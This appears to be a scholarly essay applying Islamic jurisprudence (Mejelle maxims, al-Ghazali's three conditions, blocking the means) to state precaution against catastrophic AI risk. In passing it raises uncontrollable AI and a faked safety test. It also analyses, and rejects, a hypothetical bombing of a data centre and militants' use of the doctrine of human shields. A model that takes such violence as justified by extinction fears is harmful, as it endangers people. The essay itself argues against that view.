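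According to WikiShia's *Physician's Liability*, Muslim jurists also agree that someone who treats patients without medical knowledge is liable for any death or injury that results. The jurists who wanted to bar such a person from practice evidently did not think liability was enough. A ban protects future patients from harm that could otherwise only be compensated afterwards.

Ibn Ashur, following 'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam, notes that someone who damages another person's property normally has to pay for it, but a judge who gives a mistaken verdict does not. If judges had to pay, few people would agree to serve, so the wrongly sentenced person bears a private harm to keep the courts working. This case is weak support for giving AI companies similar immunity, which they might seek on the ground that fear of lawsuits discourages useful research. An AI company chooses the risk and keeps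 the profit, whereas a judge decides disputes that other people bring and has no stake in the outcome.

The maxim does not allow the public to take whatever it wants from an individual. Article 964 of the code, in *Book IX Interdiction, Constraint and Pre-emption* (2012), allows a court to restrain the ignorant physician from practice, which endangers people, but not from dealing with his own property. Kamali cites a further maxim, that people should eliminate harm within reasonable bounds. His example is that nobody should use a sword against a thief if a blow from a stick will stop him.

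Other articles of the Mejelle set similar limits. Article 25 forbids removing a harm by causing an equivalent one, though article 27 allows causing a lesser harm to remove a severe one. Under article 33, even a starving person who eats someone else's bread must later pay for it, which suggests that the public should compensate an innocent owner whose property it uses in an emergency.

Life has stronger protection than income or property. Ibn Ashur insists that the life of a poor, senile and diseased person from whom society can expect no benefit is as sacred as any other. He feared that if people began to judge which lives were useful, no vulnerable person would be safe. Article 26 therefore cannot justify killing an unproductive patient to free a hospital bed. Al-Ghazali accepted the sacrifice of innocent people only under strict conditions, including that the danger threatened the whole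 community.

### When rulers and companies claim the public interest

Anyone with power can describe his own interest as the public's. Under article 58 of the Mejelle, a ruler's control over subjects "is dependent upon the public welfare", so an order that serves only the ruler has no proper basis. But the ruler usually decides what the public welfare requires. A government could cite the risk of AI catastrophe to justify watching its critics, or seizing a profitable company and handing it to an ally. This worry has a precedent in twentieth-century Egypt, where scholars used an expansive idea of public benefit to extend the state's discretion over nearly the whole of the law.

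Jurists offer several safeguards. Rulers are supposed to consult (shura) before they act. Under article 97, nobody may take another person's property without a legal reason, and under article 59, a private guardian, such as the trustee of a religious endowment, has a stronger claim than the court to manage the property in their care. A court that interdicts a spendthrift or debtor must also announce the reason in public, and the interdiction has no effect until the person has heard of it. If a ministry had to treat AI companies the same way, it would publish its reasons for stopping a model, and outside experts could dispute them.

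These safeguards work only if the courts are independent of the ruler. Article 58 gives a subject grounds for complaint, but no way to enforce it against a government that ignores the courts. It still places the burden of justification on the official, so a minister who wants to close a laboratory has to name the public harm and explain why closing this laboratory would reduce it.

Companies can misuse the idea of public interest as easily as governments can. A large developer might ask the state to ban a smaller rival's model in the name of safety, when its real concern is market share. Ibn Ashur discusses two traders in the same line of business, each of whom would gain if the other gave up. He considers their interests equal and applies the rule that people are free to trade, so a trader can't be stopped just because his competition causes the other a loss. To justify a ban on this reasoning,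 the large developer would have to show that the rival's model endangers people other than itself.

Freedom to trade is not absolute either. Ibn Ashur recalls that the caliph Umar forced merchants who were hoarding food to sell it, although merchants are normally free to choose whether to sell. By the same reasoning, a state could perhaps require a developer to disclose a dangerous flaw that its competitors' models are likely to share. The developer has a private interest in secrecy, but other people need the information, as Umar's subjects needed the food.

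### A developer with private gains and public risks

Suppose a company is about to train a powerful model, and its owners expect to make billions. Its engineers think there is some chance that people will misuse the model to kill on a large scale, or that nobody will be able to control it. A disaster would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the company and never agreed to the risk.

The Mejelle has several maxims that match gains with losses. In the text on Fandom, someone who enjoys a thing must submit to its disadvantages (article 87), and "the burden is in proportion to the benefit" (article 88). These rules settle which party to a transaction pays for what. In the code's example for a related maxim, a buyer who returns a defective animal owes no fee for having used it, because he would have borne the loss if it had died in his hands. A jurist who applies the maxims to risks for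 strangers is extending them by analogy, even though their wording seems to condemn the company's position outright.

The company's lawyers could also cite maxims in its defence. A person who merely causes someone else's act is not liable unless he intended harm (article 93), an act that the law allows gives no claim to compensation (article 91), and nobody is liable for damage that animals do of their own accord (article 94). A lawyer might compare a misbehaving AI system to a stray animal. The comparison would probably fail if jurists regard AI as a tool, as AbuTaleb and colleagues do, but a court could take years to decide. After a large enough disaster, there might be no court, no claimants and no company with the money to pay.

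Article 26 suits the case better, because it allows the state to act beforehand. If the state stops the training run, the owners lose income, which is a private harm, whereas a catastrophe caused by the run would be a public harm. The state may therefore forbid the dangerous run or the release of the model but, following the physician's case, it should leave the company its other products and its property.

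The analogy with the physician has a weak point. He is dangerous because he lacks knowledge that other physicians have, and they can examine him. AI developers are among the most skilled people in their field, but they lack knowledge that nobody has. As the United Nations panel wrote, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. One could persuasively argue that a physician who gives patients a drug that no one understands is as dangerous as an ignorant one, but a judge would still have few agreed standards for telling a reckless developer from a careful one.

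The company might also deny that its gains are purely private. If the model would help cure diseases, stopping it would harm patients as well as shareholders, and article 26 cannot settle a conflict between two public interests. But the company may not count its own profits as part of the public benefit.

### Collective duty

Even if the state may act against a dangerous project, someone has to do the work. Ibn Ashur distinguished two kinds of duty by how many people must act to produce the benefit. When everyone must act, as in the protection of life, the duty binds each individual. When one person or a group can secure the benefit for all, the duty is collective (fard kifaya). His examples of collective duties include rescue, firefighting, hosting strangers and helping the needy.

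Preventing an AI catastrophe involves both individual and collective duties. Every developer has a personal duty not to release a system that is likely to kill people, because a single release could cause a catastrophe. Nobody else can perform that duty for the developer. It still applies if a less careful rival would build the system anyway, just as a shopkeeper may not sell poison because the shop next door would sell it. Testing models, watching for misuse and preparing to shut a system down are collective duties, since a few competent teams could do this work on everyone's behalf.

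The standard example of collective duty is a funeral. If enough Muslims wash, pray over and bury a dead person, the others owe nothing more. If nobody does it, all those who knew and were able to help have sinned, as al-Shafi'i taught. Jurists disagreed about who bears the duty before anyone has acted. Most said everybody, and some said an unspecified part of the community. Al-Shatibi held that it falls on those with the ability, and that the rest must support them or press them to act.

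His version fits AI well, because few people can test a frontier model. An engineer who can test one has a direct duty to do so. A shopkeeper can't, but can pay taxes for a safety institute or demand that the government set one up. If neither does anything and a preventable disaster follows, both are at fault, the engineer presumably more so. Rulers can enforce these duties before a disaster happens. Ibn Ashur says that the law has penalties for neglecting benefits that people tend to overlook, and that if a man gives up work, the ruler should compel him to provide for his family.

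Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) held that a group is free of a collective duty once it believes, on balance, that others are performing it. This is easy to check for a funeral but harder for AI. The public may assume that companies are testing their models properly, companies may assume that regulators would have warned them of any serious problem, and regulators may assume that the companies know best. All of them might be sincere, yet the work could remain undone. Setting up an institute does not discharge the duty either if the institute lacks the means to do the work.

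It is also unclear how a duty of the Muslim community can bind the American and Chinese companies that lead AI development. Ibn Ashur held that the law addresses all humankind, but Hanafis disagreed about what this demands of non-Muslims. Şentürk notes that Hanafi jurists in Iraq thought God requires non-Muslims to fulfil all His commands, while those in Central Asia thought He requires faith first. A Muslim government cannot use either opinion to influence a laboratory in California, but it can negotiate treaties, fund its own experts and attach conditions to investments and data centres. If other countries prevent the disaster, Muslims benefit too. Until someone does, Muslims who can help still have the duty, and it becomes personal for anyone who alone can act, such as an engineer who is the only person aware that a safety test was faked.

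## Al-Ghazali's captives and the sinking ship

Article 26 of the Mejelle makes one person bear a loss to spare the public, but that loss is normally income or the freedom to practise a trade. Al-Ghazali considered whether it could ever be an innocent person's life. In *al-Mustasfa*, a book on legal theory from late in his career, he allowed this in one case and rejected it in several similar ones. His conditions matter for AI because, at first sight, they seem to rule out acting against any uncertain danger.

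### The captives

An enemy army shields itself with innocent Muslim captives, and the Muslim army cannot attack without killing them. If the Muslim army holds back, the enemy will defeat it, and the entire Muslim community will face death or captivity.

No text permits the soldiers to kill the captives, and explicit texts forbid taking innocent life. Al-Ghazali still thought the attack could be lawful, and *The Legal Philosophy of al-Ghazali* (Moosa, 1995) sets out his argument. The captives will probably die whatever the army does. The purpose of the law is to prevent killing or, where that is impossible, to minimize it. So an attack that kills a few captives and saves everyone else comes closer to that purpose than holding back does.

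Al-Ghazali, like al-Shatibi after him, inferred this aim of the law from many separate indications rather than a single verse. *Al-Ghazālī's Theory of Munasaba* (Qomariyah, 1994) explains that al-Ghazali thought there was still guidance where there was no text. But in a passage translated in *Islamic Legal Thought* (Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky, 2013), he accuses anyone who legislates from public interest alone of making up law.

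The captives case rests on an unrestricted interest, one that no text endorses or rejects, and al-Ghazali set three conditions for accepting it:

- The interest must be necessary (daruriyya). It has to protect one of the five goods in the necessity tier, and there must be no other way to protect it.
- It must be certain (qat'iyya). The army has to know that the community will perish unless it attacks.
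- It must be universal (kulliyya). It has to concern the community as a whole, and not just some of its members.

Al-Ghazali softened the condition of certainty almost at once. Nobody can be sure how a war will end, and he conceded that the point was debatable and that the jurists of Iraq had two opinions on the case, but he held that a probability close to certainty is enough. That standard is still far stricter than the preponderant belief on which jurists usually act. Moosa concludes that al-Ghazali cared more about universality than about certainty.

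Al-Ghazali also answers an imaginary opponent, who objects that an army can decline to fight without going against any purpose of the law. He replies that declining here would mean the extermination of Islam, and that the survival of the religion is plainly one of the law's purposes. The opponent then says that nobody may discount an individual's life for the sake of the whole without a text that allows it. Al-Ghazali answers that the law's preference for the whole over the part is clear from more than one text.

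The second objection is more serious. The law often prefers the community to the individual, as when it stops an ignorant physician from practising, but such rules take away a person's work or money, and it is a large step from there to killing an innocent person. Abou El Fadl (1999), in *The Rules of Killing at War*, finds a general tension in classical writing on warfare between rules based on ultimate benefits and principles that hold regardless of benefit. Al-Ghazali tried to satisfy both, and his other cases show how little killing he was willing to allow.

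### The fortress, the ship and the starving group

In the fortress case, an enemy makes a fort impregnable by using a single Muslim as a shield. The fort poses no serious threat to Muslims at large. Al-Ghazali forbade killing the shield, because the army does not need the fort and cannot be sure of taking it even if the shield is killed. The interest is therefore neither necessary nor certain. Moosa adds that the interest is obviously not universal either, although al-Ghazali did not say so.

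The harder case is a sinking ship with a few people on board, who will all drown unless they throw someone into the sea. Al-Ghazali did not allow them to throw anyone overboard, even if they chose the victim by lot. The interest here is the protection of life, there is no other way to protect it, and on the facts as he states them the outcome is as certain as in the captives case. The interest fails only because it is not universal, since the people on board are limited in number and the Muslim community would survive their deaths.

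Al-Ghazali said the same of a starving group who could survive by eating one of their members. They are not permitted to do it, whether or not they draw lots. This interest too is necessary and possibly certain, but not universal.

Someone who only counted lives would decide both cases the other way. If there are ten people on the ship, throwing one overboard saves nine. The captives would probably have died anyway, but so would the person thrown overboard, so that argument cannot justify the attack on the enemy army. Al-Ghazali anticipated the question of why he preferred the many in one case and not in the others. He answered in *al-Mustasfa* that consensus rules out preferring the larger number merely because it is larger. If a tyrant threatens to kill two people unless they kill a third, they may not kill the third, and two starving Muslims may not eat another.

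Moosa describes al-Ghazali's reasoning about the captives as at times "crudely utilitarian". The label does not fit his reasoning about the ship well, since a utilitarian would have no reason to let everyone drown. Al-Ghazali seems to have seen the destruction of the community as a different kind of loss from the death of many of its members. After a shipwreck, other Muslims can still bury the dead, raise their children and practise the religion, which nobody could do if the whole community perished.

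It is less clear how large a disaster must be to count as universal. Ibn Ashur later used the same word for interests that concern an entire country or very large numbers of people. By his definition, an epidemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would easily qualify. Al-Ghazali contrasted a limited number with the whole community, so a jurist relying on him could argue either way about such an epidemic.

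In three further cases, al-Ghazali rejected a harmful act because its benefit was too uncertain or a milder measure was available. One was whether a person may cut off his own gangrenous hand to save his life. The law allows some injury to the body for the patient's good, as in bloodletting, but al-Ghazali worried that the cut might itself kill the patient. Without certainty of a cure, the benefit fails the second condition.

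Al-Ghazali was asked whether the authorities may torture a suspected thief to recover stolen goods. He agreed that recovering them would serve a public interest, but held that torturing an innocent man is worse than letting a guilty one escape.

The last of these cases concerns an agitator who incites disorder, pillage and killing, but whose crime does not carry the death penalty. Al-Ghazali would imprison him for life rather than execute him. His questioner pointed out that the government might be weak, and that a new one might grant the prisoner an amnesty. Al-Ghazali dismissed these as imaginary scenarios that could not justify a killing.

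Al-Ghazali was not always so strict. He thought a jurist could reasonably favour executing a heretic who had hidden his unbelief and then claimed to repent, since he might only be pretending again. His questioner accused him of inconsistency, because the Prophet had said that a profession of faith protects a person's life. Al-Ghazali replied that the saying might not cover people whose heresy consists of concealment, and conceded that other jurists could disagree. Because he was interpreting a text, the case is not a direct exception to the three conditions, but it shows that he could justify a killing on other grounds.

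### How later jurists received the conditions

Al-Najran (2023), in *The condition of interest between amplitude and narrowness*, traces the conditions for unrestricted interests through the two centuries after al-Ghazali and finds that jurists did not agree on them. Some thought al-Ghazali had allowed too much, and others dropped his conditions altogether.

The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (d. 1223) rejected arguments from unrestricted interests even when they protect a necessity. He reasoned that nothing shows that God wants life protected by every possible means. The law could deter more crime by mutilating murderers, or by executing thieves and people who drink wine, but it does not. Al-Najran objects that texts already fix these penalties, so they are not examples of interests that the texts do not address. He also finds many arguments from necessity and need in Ibn Qudama's own legal manuals.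 The objections seem fair, but they do not refute Ibn Qudama's main point.

Al-Amidi (d. 1233) also refused to act on unrestricted interests, even where the benefit was probable. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, had a reputation for accepting them. Al-Amidi suggested that if this was true, Malik must have meant only interests that were necessary, universal and certain. Al-Najran says this misdescribes Malik, whose school accepted unrestricted interests much more widely.

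Ibn Rushd (d. 1198), the philosopher and judge, worried that interests vary with time and circumstance. He wrote that people who base rulings on them are making law rather than deriving it. Elsewhere he allowed them within limits, if they resembled interests the law already recognises.

Al-Razi summarised al-Ghazali's discussion but sided with Malik, requiring only that the benefit outweigh the harm. He argued that we know for certain that the law endorses any benefit that outweighs its harm. If we judge that a measure probably does more good than harm, we must also judge that the law probably endorses it, and that probability is enough to act on.

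Ibn al-Tilimsani (d. 1246), who wrote a commentary on one of al-Razi's books, thought this gave reason too much authority. He argued that people can use reason to recognise that theft is harmful and that some penalty should deter it, but not to work out that the penalty is amputation or how much a thief must steal to incur it. He insisted that even jurists who accept unrestricted interests should require them to be certain, universal and necessary.

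Al-Qarafi accepted unrestricted interests at every tier, including embellishments, unless a stronger principle opposed them. His best evidence was that the Prophet's Companions collected the Qur'an into a single volume, set up registers, minted coins and opened a prison, all without precedent and simply because these things were useful. He added that every school of law argues from benefit in practice, including schools whose theorists deny it.

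Other jurists applied the conditions only to the captives and similar cases, not to every argument from public interest. Al-Qurtubi (d. 1273), a Maliki commentator on the Qur'an, thought that nobody should dispute the killing of human shields when all three conditions hold. His school accepted other unrestricted interests far more freely, so he probably did not mean the conditions as a general rule. Taj al-Din al-Subki (d. 1370) read al-Ghazali as requiring them before a jurist could be certain that an interest counts, not before it could count at all. He also repeated al-Ghazali's remark that near certainty is as good as certainty.

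### How militants loosened the rule

The CIA has published files from Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, including two Arabic texts on killing people who are among the enemy. One of them, *قتل من لا يجوز قتله* ("Killing Those Whom It Is Not Permitted to Kill"), cites manuals of several schools. It attributes to most jurists the view that whenever holding back would cause harm, Muslims may fight an enemy, and may even have to, although Muslims used as human shields will die.

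That is a much weaker test than al-Ghazali's. Holding back from almost any military operation causes some harm, so a commander could always claim to meet it. Al-Qaeda and its allies have used the doctrine of shields to excuse bombings that killed Muslim passers-by. Such bombings fail all three of al-Ghazali's conditions, because the passers-by are not shielding an army about to destroy the community, the bombers have other options, and they cannot be confident that the attack will achieve anything.

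The other text, *الفصل الثامن التترس* ("Chapter Eight: Human Shields"), records that classical jurists disagreed. Someone asked Malik whether Muslims could set fire to enemy ships with Muslim captives on board. He disapproved, citing Qur'an 48:25, in which God withholds punishment from the people of Mecca because believers live among them. The chapter notes that later Malikis differed from him. A reader of the chapter would have known that a respected jurist opposed attacking even enemy fighters when the attack would endanger captives.

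People worried about AI could misuse the argument in the same way. Extinction is a greater harm than any the militants had in mind, so someone who fears it could find it even easier to believe that the usual limits no longer apply.

### Whether the conditions defeat precaution about AI

Human extinction would meet the condition of universality more fully than the defeat al-Ghazali imagined, because no community would survive. Preventing it would also protect life and lineage, which are in the necessity tier. But extinction from AI is not certain or nearly certain, and experts disagree about whether it is even plausible. A jurist therefore could not compare the danger to an enemy army already in the field.

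An opponent of AI regulation could use Al-Ghazali's conditions to argue that Islamic law gives no basis for restricting AI because of the danger of extinction. The opponent would say that no text mentions AI, so any restriction on it must rest on an unrestricted interest. Al-Ghazali accepted such an interest only if it was necessary, certain and universal, and the opponent would say that the danger of extinction is not certain.

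This argument depends on applying the three conditions to every measure that serves the public interest. Al-Ghazali's cases suggest a narrower use. He needed the conditions for the captives because the army proposed to kill innocent people, which the law firmly forbids. The cases of the fortress, the ship and the starving group also involve killing innocent people. A government that requires a company to test a model, or to delay its release by six months, does not propose to kill anyone. The company normally has a right to sell its product, but that right is far weaker than a captive's right not to be killed.

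Al-Ghazali's ruling on taxes supports this reading. He allowed a ruler to impose a tax without precedent on the wealthy if the army had too little money to defend the borders, because people facing two evils should avoid the worse one. He did not require proof that an enemy was about to destroy the whole community. Al-Qarafi reports a similar ruling by al-Juwayni, who let a ruler with an empty treasury place a permanent levy on crops to protect the Muslims, as long as he did not spend it on palaces and luxuries. Al-Qarafi noted that the texts seem to oppose such a levy, since the Prophet said that nobody may take a Muslim's property without his willing consent. So even when they had to overcome a prohibition, these jurists required less than near certainty if the cost was money.

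Al-Ghazali's *Shifāʾ al-ghalīl fī bayān al-shubah waʾl-mukhīl wa-masālik al-taʿlīl* (modern edition 1971), an earlier work, is more explicit. It discusses punishments that the law leaves to the discretion of governors, who may be lenient with one offender and severe with another. Al-Ghazali writes that scholars who disagree about basing rulings on public interest agree that governors should follow it in such matters, which texts and consensus have entrusted to them. However, a discretionary punishment may not exceed the fixed penalties.

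A jurist would have to extend the passage by analogy, because licensing a laboratory differs from punishing an offender. The extension seems reasonable, since in both cases an official chooses among lawful measures according to circumstances and can change the decision when circumstances change.

The opponent can reply that Moosa presents the three conditions as tests for any unrestricted interest, and that al-Amidi and Ibn al-Tilimsani also took them to be general. This is a plausible reading of *al-Mustasfa*. A jurist who adopts it probably could not declare that God forbids training advanced AI models solely because of an uncertain danger of extinction. But he could still accept a ministry's order to test a model before release, because that order is an act of government, not a new rule of divine law. The strict reading therefore restricts a mufti's rulings on AI more than it restricts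 state action.

On balance, the conditions do not rule out precaution. But a precaution is justified only if the danger is likely enough to meet the ordinary standards for acting on a harm, and the restriction does more good than harm.

The conditions apply in full to violent measures. Suppose a group believes that a model in training will end humanity, and plans to blow up the data centre with its night staff inside. Its members might argue that the staff would die in the extinction anyway, as the captives would have died at the enemy's hands. The interest would be universal if they are right about the model, but it is not certain, because the model may turn out to be harmless, and even if it is dangerous, another company could train a similar one elsewhere. The killing is also not necessary while a court or regulator could order the company to stop. The group might answer that the courts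 are weak and that a future government will let the company resume. Al-Ghazali considered almost the same argument about the agitator and would not allow an execution on that basis.

Measures such as seizing a company's computer chips or closing it permanently fall between a safety test and a bombing. They do not kill anyone, but they override the owner's rights much more severely than a delay does. Al-Ghazali never says so, but his cases suggest that a measure needs stronger evidence when it overrides a more serious prohibition. On that view, a government could order safety tests with fairly modest evidence of danger, but it would need considerably stronger evidence to seize a company's property or close it permanently.

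## How likely a harm must be before it counts

An official who orders safety tests or closes a laboratory must believe that the danger is real, but can seldom prove it. Jurists faced the same problem in ordinary cases, such as whether a sea voyage was safe or whether a sale hid a loan at interest. They named the degrees of belief and argued about how strong a belief must be before anyone acts on it.

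### Degrees of belief

Certainty (yaqin) leaves no room for the opposite. Preponderant belief (ghalabat al-zann) is belief that something is clearly more likely than not. Doubt (shakk) is an even balance between two possibilities, and fancy (wahm) is the less likely possibility when they are uneven. A farmer who sees dark clouds and thinks there is an 80% chance of rain has a preponderant belief that it will rain, and the remaining 20% is a fancy that it will stay dry. The percentages are a modern addition, since jurists described which way the mind leans without putting numbers on it.

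'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam argued in *Qawa'id al-Ahkam* that people have to rely on well-founded conjecture for most worldly decisions. Merchants travel expecting a profit and physicians prescribe expecting a cure, though neither can be sure. He thought that only an ignorant person would give up benefits that usually follow because such conjectures are occasionally wrong. By his reasoning, a ministry may act on a probable danger from AI without waiting for proof, and a hospital may use an AI diagnostic system that is usually right.

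An imagined harm, by contrast, does not count. Article 74 of the Mejelle reads: "No weight is attached to mere supposition." The code applies this to a man with a window above head height. His neighbour cannot make him close it just because the man could climb a ladder and look into the rooms where the neighbour's women live.

A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe therefore seems to count as a fancy, which the law ignores. Article 73 makes this less clear. Its example is a dying man who admits that he owes money to one of his heirs. The admission proves nothing unless the other heirs confirm it, because he may be trying to cheat them, and his illness gives some ground for the suspicion. If a healthy man makes the same admission, the suspicion is mere supposition and the admission stands. Under this article, a suspicion counts if it rests on evidence, even if the man is probably telling the truth.

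"Fancy" can mean a possibility that is less likely than its opposite, or one that no evidence supports. A 10% chance of disaster is a fancy by the first definition but not necessarily by the second. The examples in articles 73 and 74 fit the second definition better. Article 42, which gives effect to what commonly happens and not to what happens rarely, fits the first. The definition a jurist chooses largely determines whether they will consider the danger from AI at all.

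There is some evidence that jurists required a lower probability of harm when life was at stake. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277), of the Shafi'i school, considered whether a pilgrim must travel to Mecca by sea. If the pilgrim would probably arrive safely, he had to go, and if he would probably drown, he was not allowed to. Jurists of the school disagreed about even odds, but al-Nawawi thought it sounder to forbid the voyage in that case too. An even chance of drowning is still far higher than most estimates of the danger from AI.

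### Blocking the means

Jurists worked out these thresholds most fully for blocking the means (sadd al-dhara'i'), which is forbidding an otherwise permitted act because it leads to harm. The usual proof text is Qur'an 6:108, which forbids Muslims to insult idols because the idolaters might insult God in return. Kamali, in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, explains that jurists judge the act by the result one should expect, regardless of the person's intention or the actual outcome. Insulting the idols is wrong even if the speaker means well and nobody retaliates. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend a dangerous release by saying that it meant well or that nothing has gone wrong yet.

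Al-Shatibi sorted acts that may unintentionally harm others by how likely the harm is. Al-Raysuni quotes his examples. *İbn Âşûr'un Sedd-i Zerâi İlkesine Yaklaşımı* (Yusufoğlu 2022), a Turkish study of Ibn Ashur's view of the doctrine of sadd al-dhara'i, gives al-Shatibi's rulings.

| Likelihood of harm | Al-Shatibi's example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, in the ordinary course of things | Digging a well behind a door in the dark, so that whoever comes in will fall | Forbidden |
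| Most of the time | Selling weapons to people at war, or grapes to a winemaker | Forbidden |
| Often, but not most of the time | Certain sales on credit | Disputed |
| Rarely | Digging a well where nobody is likely to fall in | Permitted |

Al-Shatibi hesitated even over the well dug behind a door, because the digger has a lawful purpose. But the digger knows that somebody will fall in, and that knowledge decides the case against him. The rules on compensation are less settled. Kamali describes a man who digs a well on his own land so close to his neighbour's wall that the wall collapses. Some jurists held that he owed nothing because he was using his own property, while others required him to pay.

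Al-Shatibi forbade selling grapes to a winemaker because, in practical matters, he treated preponderant belief as equal to knowledge. He reported that all jurists agreed such sales were forbidden, but according to Kamali, two modern scholars, Abu Zahra and Badran, found that only the Malikis and Hanbalis had declared them so. Jurists do agree that acts unlikely to cause harm are permitted. Anyone may grow grapes, even though somebody might make wine from them, and anyone may speak the truth to a tyrant, even though trouble might follow.

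Jurists disagree mainly about acts that often lead to harm but do not usually do so. In Kamali's example, one man sells another a garment for ten rials, payable in six months, and immediately buys it back for eight rials in cash. The buyer is left with eight rials and a debt of ten, which amounts to a loan at interest. But some people make such sales for innocent reasons. Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal (d. 855), the founder of the Hanbali school, forbade them out of caution. Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i replied that trade is lawful by default, and that frequent abuse does not make a particular sale unlawful unless a jurist knows, or has a preponderant belief, that it will lead to interest.

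Kamali prefers the cautious view. One argument for it is that every school forbids an unrelated man and woman to be alone together, though nobody claims that most such meetings end in adultery. A follower of al-Shafi'i could answer that the Prophet himself forbade these meetings, and that jurists have no authority to invent similar precautions.

Yusufoğlu describes the schools differently. He says the Hanafis also reject buy-back sales, but because of a report about the Prophet's wife 'A'isha. In the report, a woman sold a slave on credit for 800 dirhams and bought the slave back for 600 in cash, and 'A'isha condemned both sales. In his account, the Hanbalis reject buy-back sales as a trick, and only the Shafi'is accept them, because they judge a contract by its form. If this is right, the schools disagree more about why these sales are forbidden than about whether they are.

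Scholars also disagree about al-Shafi'i's own position. Carr's *Does the Shafi'i school use Sadd al-Dharia' as a source of law?* answers that it does not, but Wan Hassan, Abdullah and Man's *Pemikiran Imam al-Syafi'i Mengenai Sadd al-Dhara'i'* contends that al-Shafi'i applied the idea indirectly in many of his opinions. The Zahiris are the only school to reject the doctrine outright.

### One act and a whole practice

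According to Yusufoğlu, Ibn Ashur argued that Malik banned buy-back sales because of their combined effect. The sales had spread, and together they did the same damage as open lending at interest, so the honesty of a particular buyer and seller made no difference. Ibn Ashur thought other jurists had misunderstood the ban. They took it to rest on suspicion of the two parties, and some concluded that people of good character should be free to make such sales.

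The caliph Umar seems to have reasoned similarly. Kamali recounts that Umar told an official, Hudhayfa, to divorce his Jewish wife. When Hudhayfa asked whether the marriage was unlawful, Umar said it was not, but that other men might follow Hudhayfa's example.

This matters for AI because the risk from one act can be tiny while the risk from the whole practice is large. Suppose companies release 1,000 models, and each release has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one release does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The practice of releasing models would then belong among the acts that usually lead to harm, even though each release, taken alone, would be classed as an act that rarely does.

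Jurists did not always add up risks in this way. If many people grow grapes, someone will certainly make wine, yet jurists still let everyone grow them. They must have weighed the good that grapes do against the harm of wine, as well as how often that harm occurs.

### Grave harms that are unlikely

Several jurists took the size of the harm into account. *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ* (Shamsuddin 2024) reports that al-Burhani, who wrote a modern study of the doctrine, considered a means strong enough to block if it often leads to harm or if the harm is dangerous enough. Ibn Taymiyya forbade even acts that only occasionally lead to something prohibited, unless they bring a benefit that outweighs it.

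As Yusufoğlu explains, Ibn Ashur would not restrict a person's private rights because of an unlikely harm to another individual. But he thought the government should prevent even unlikely harms when they threaten the community. He used this distinction to explain earlier jurists' observation that rulers have wider discretion than judges when they look after the public interest.

Ibn Ashur's proof text is Qur'an 26:56, where Pharaoh, having just told his troops that the escaping Israelites are few and full of hatred, adds that "we" are a vigilant people. Ibn Ashur took the remark as a sound principle of government, even though a bad ruler said it. The verse is an awkward choice because Pharaoh was using a remote threat to justify hunting down people he had enslaved, and a modern government could use an unlikely AI disaster to justify similar abuses.

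The Mu'tazila, an early school of theologians, held that people can discover some obligations by reason, without revelation, including a broader duty to protect themselves from harm, even harm they only suspect. 'Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025) used this duty to explain why anybody should inquire into God's existence. A person hears that he may have a creator who will punish him for ingratitude. He does not know whether this is true, but his fear gives him a reason to find out. In this argument, the suspected harm obliges him only to investigate, not to act as though he already knew the answer.

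Twelver Shi'i scholars, who also give reason a large role, call the principle the duty to avert possible harm (daf' al-darar al-muhtamal) and have argued at length about how far it extends. Muhammad Kazim al-Khurasani (d. 1911) applied it to punishment in the afterlife but denied that reason requires people to avert every possible worldly harm. He pointed out that people sensibly accept even harms they know will happen when they have a good enough purpose. A patient who agrees to a painful operation is an example.

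Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr (d. 1980) held that when it is uncertain what God requires, both the probability of a requirement and its importance matter. A small chance of a very important requirement can therefore outweigh a good chance of a minor one. Al-Sadr was writing about possible divine commands, so applying his reasoning to a pandemic or a runaway AI system extends it, though in a fairly natural way.

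The claim that a harm's size can make up for its low probability can be put as simple arithmetic. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people averages out to 80 million deaths, which is worse than a disaster certain to kill ten million. None of these scholars made this calculation. Al-Ghazali would presumably not have accepted it as a complete guide to action, since he would not let ten people on a sinking ship drown one to save the other nine.

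### Al-Ghazali's wager

Al-Ghazali used a similar argument about the afterlife. In the section on repentance in his *Ihya' 'Ulum al-Din*, he imagines a man who leaves his food for a moment and a stranger who tells him that a snake has put venom in it. The stranger may be lying, but the man will not touch the food, however delicious it is, because missing a meal is a much smaller loss than dying. Al-Ghazali argues that the prophets and scholars who warn of hell are far more credible than a stranger, and that hell is far worse than poison, so even a man who doubts them should repent.

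Elsewhere in the *Ihya'*, al-Ghazali repeats a remark that tradition says 'Ali, the Prophet's cousin, made to an unbeliever. If the unbeliever is right, both of them are safe, but if 'Ali is right, he is safe and the unbeliever is lost. Al-Ghazali adds that 'Ali had no doubts himself and was only adapting his argument to his listener.

The wager is therefore advice for a doubter, and al-Ghazali did not offer it as a rule for judges. It also concerns a man's decision about his own meal. A regulator who bans an AI model takes it away from other people, and if the model helps doctors, some of those people may need it to live. Al-Ghazali could accept a stranger's word as a reason to skip a meal but demand near certainty before an army killed captives, probably because a mistake about the meal would only leave a man hungry, while a mistake about the captives would kill them needlessly.

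Another of al-Ghazali's comparisons suits AI better. A man is told that there is a lion behind him and that he can see it if he turns round. He replies that he will not turn round until he knows the warning is true. Al-Ghazali thought this was obviously foolish, because looking takes almost no effort. Testing a model before release takes much more effort, but it is also a way to check whether a warning is true. A company that refuses to test until someone proves the danger is in the same position as the man who refuses to look.

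### The objection from imagined disasters

If a large enough loss can make up for any improbability, someone can justify any demand by imagining a larger loss. Suppose a man threatens to destroy the world by sorcery unless a town pays him, and the town's leaders put the chance that he can do it at one in a billion. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is eight deaths, and most towns would pay a modest sum to save eight people. If the leaders hesitate, he can raise the expected loss by threatening all future generations as well.

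Shamsuddin lists rulings in which Malaysian muftis used blocking the means to prohibit FaceApp, which alters photographs of faces, and the video service TikTok, because they feared for users' morals. He also reports a warning from the Egyptian Fatwa House that excessive caution leads people to give up acts that are permitted or even obligatory. Kamali gives the example of an honest man who refuses to look after an orphan's property for fear of doing something wrong with it, which may leave the orphan with nobody to protect him.

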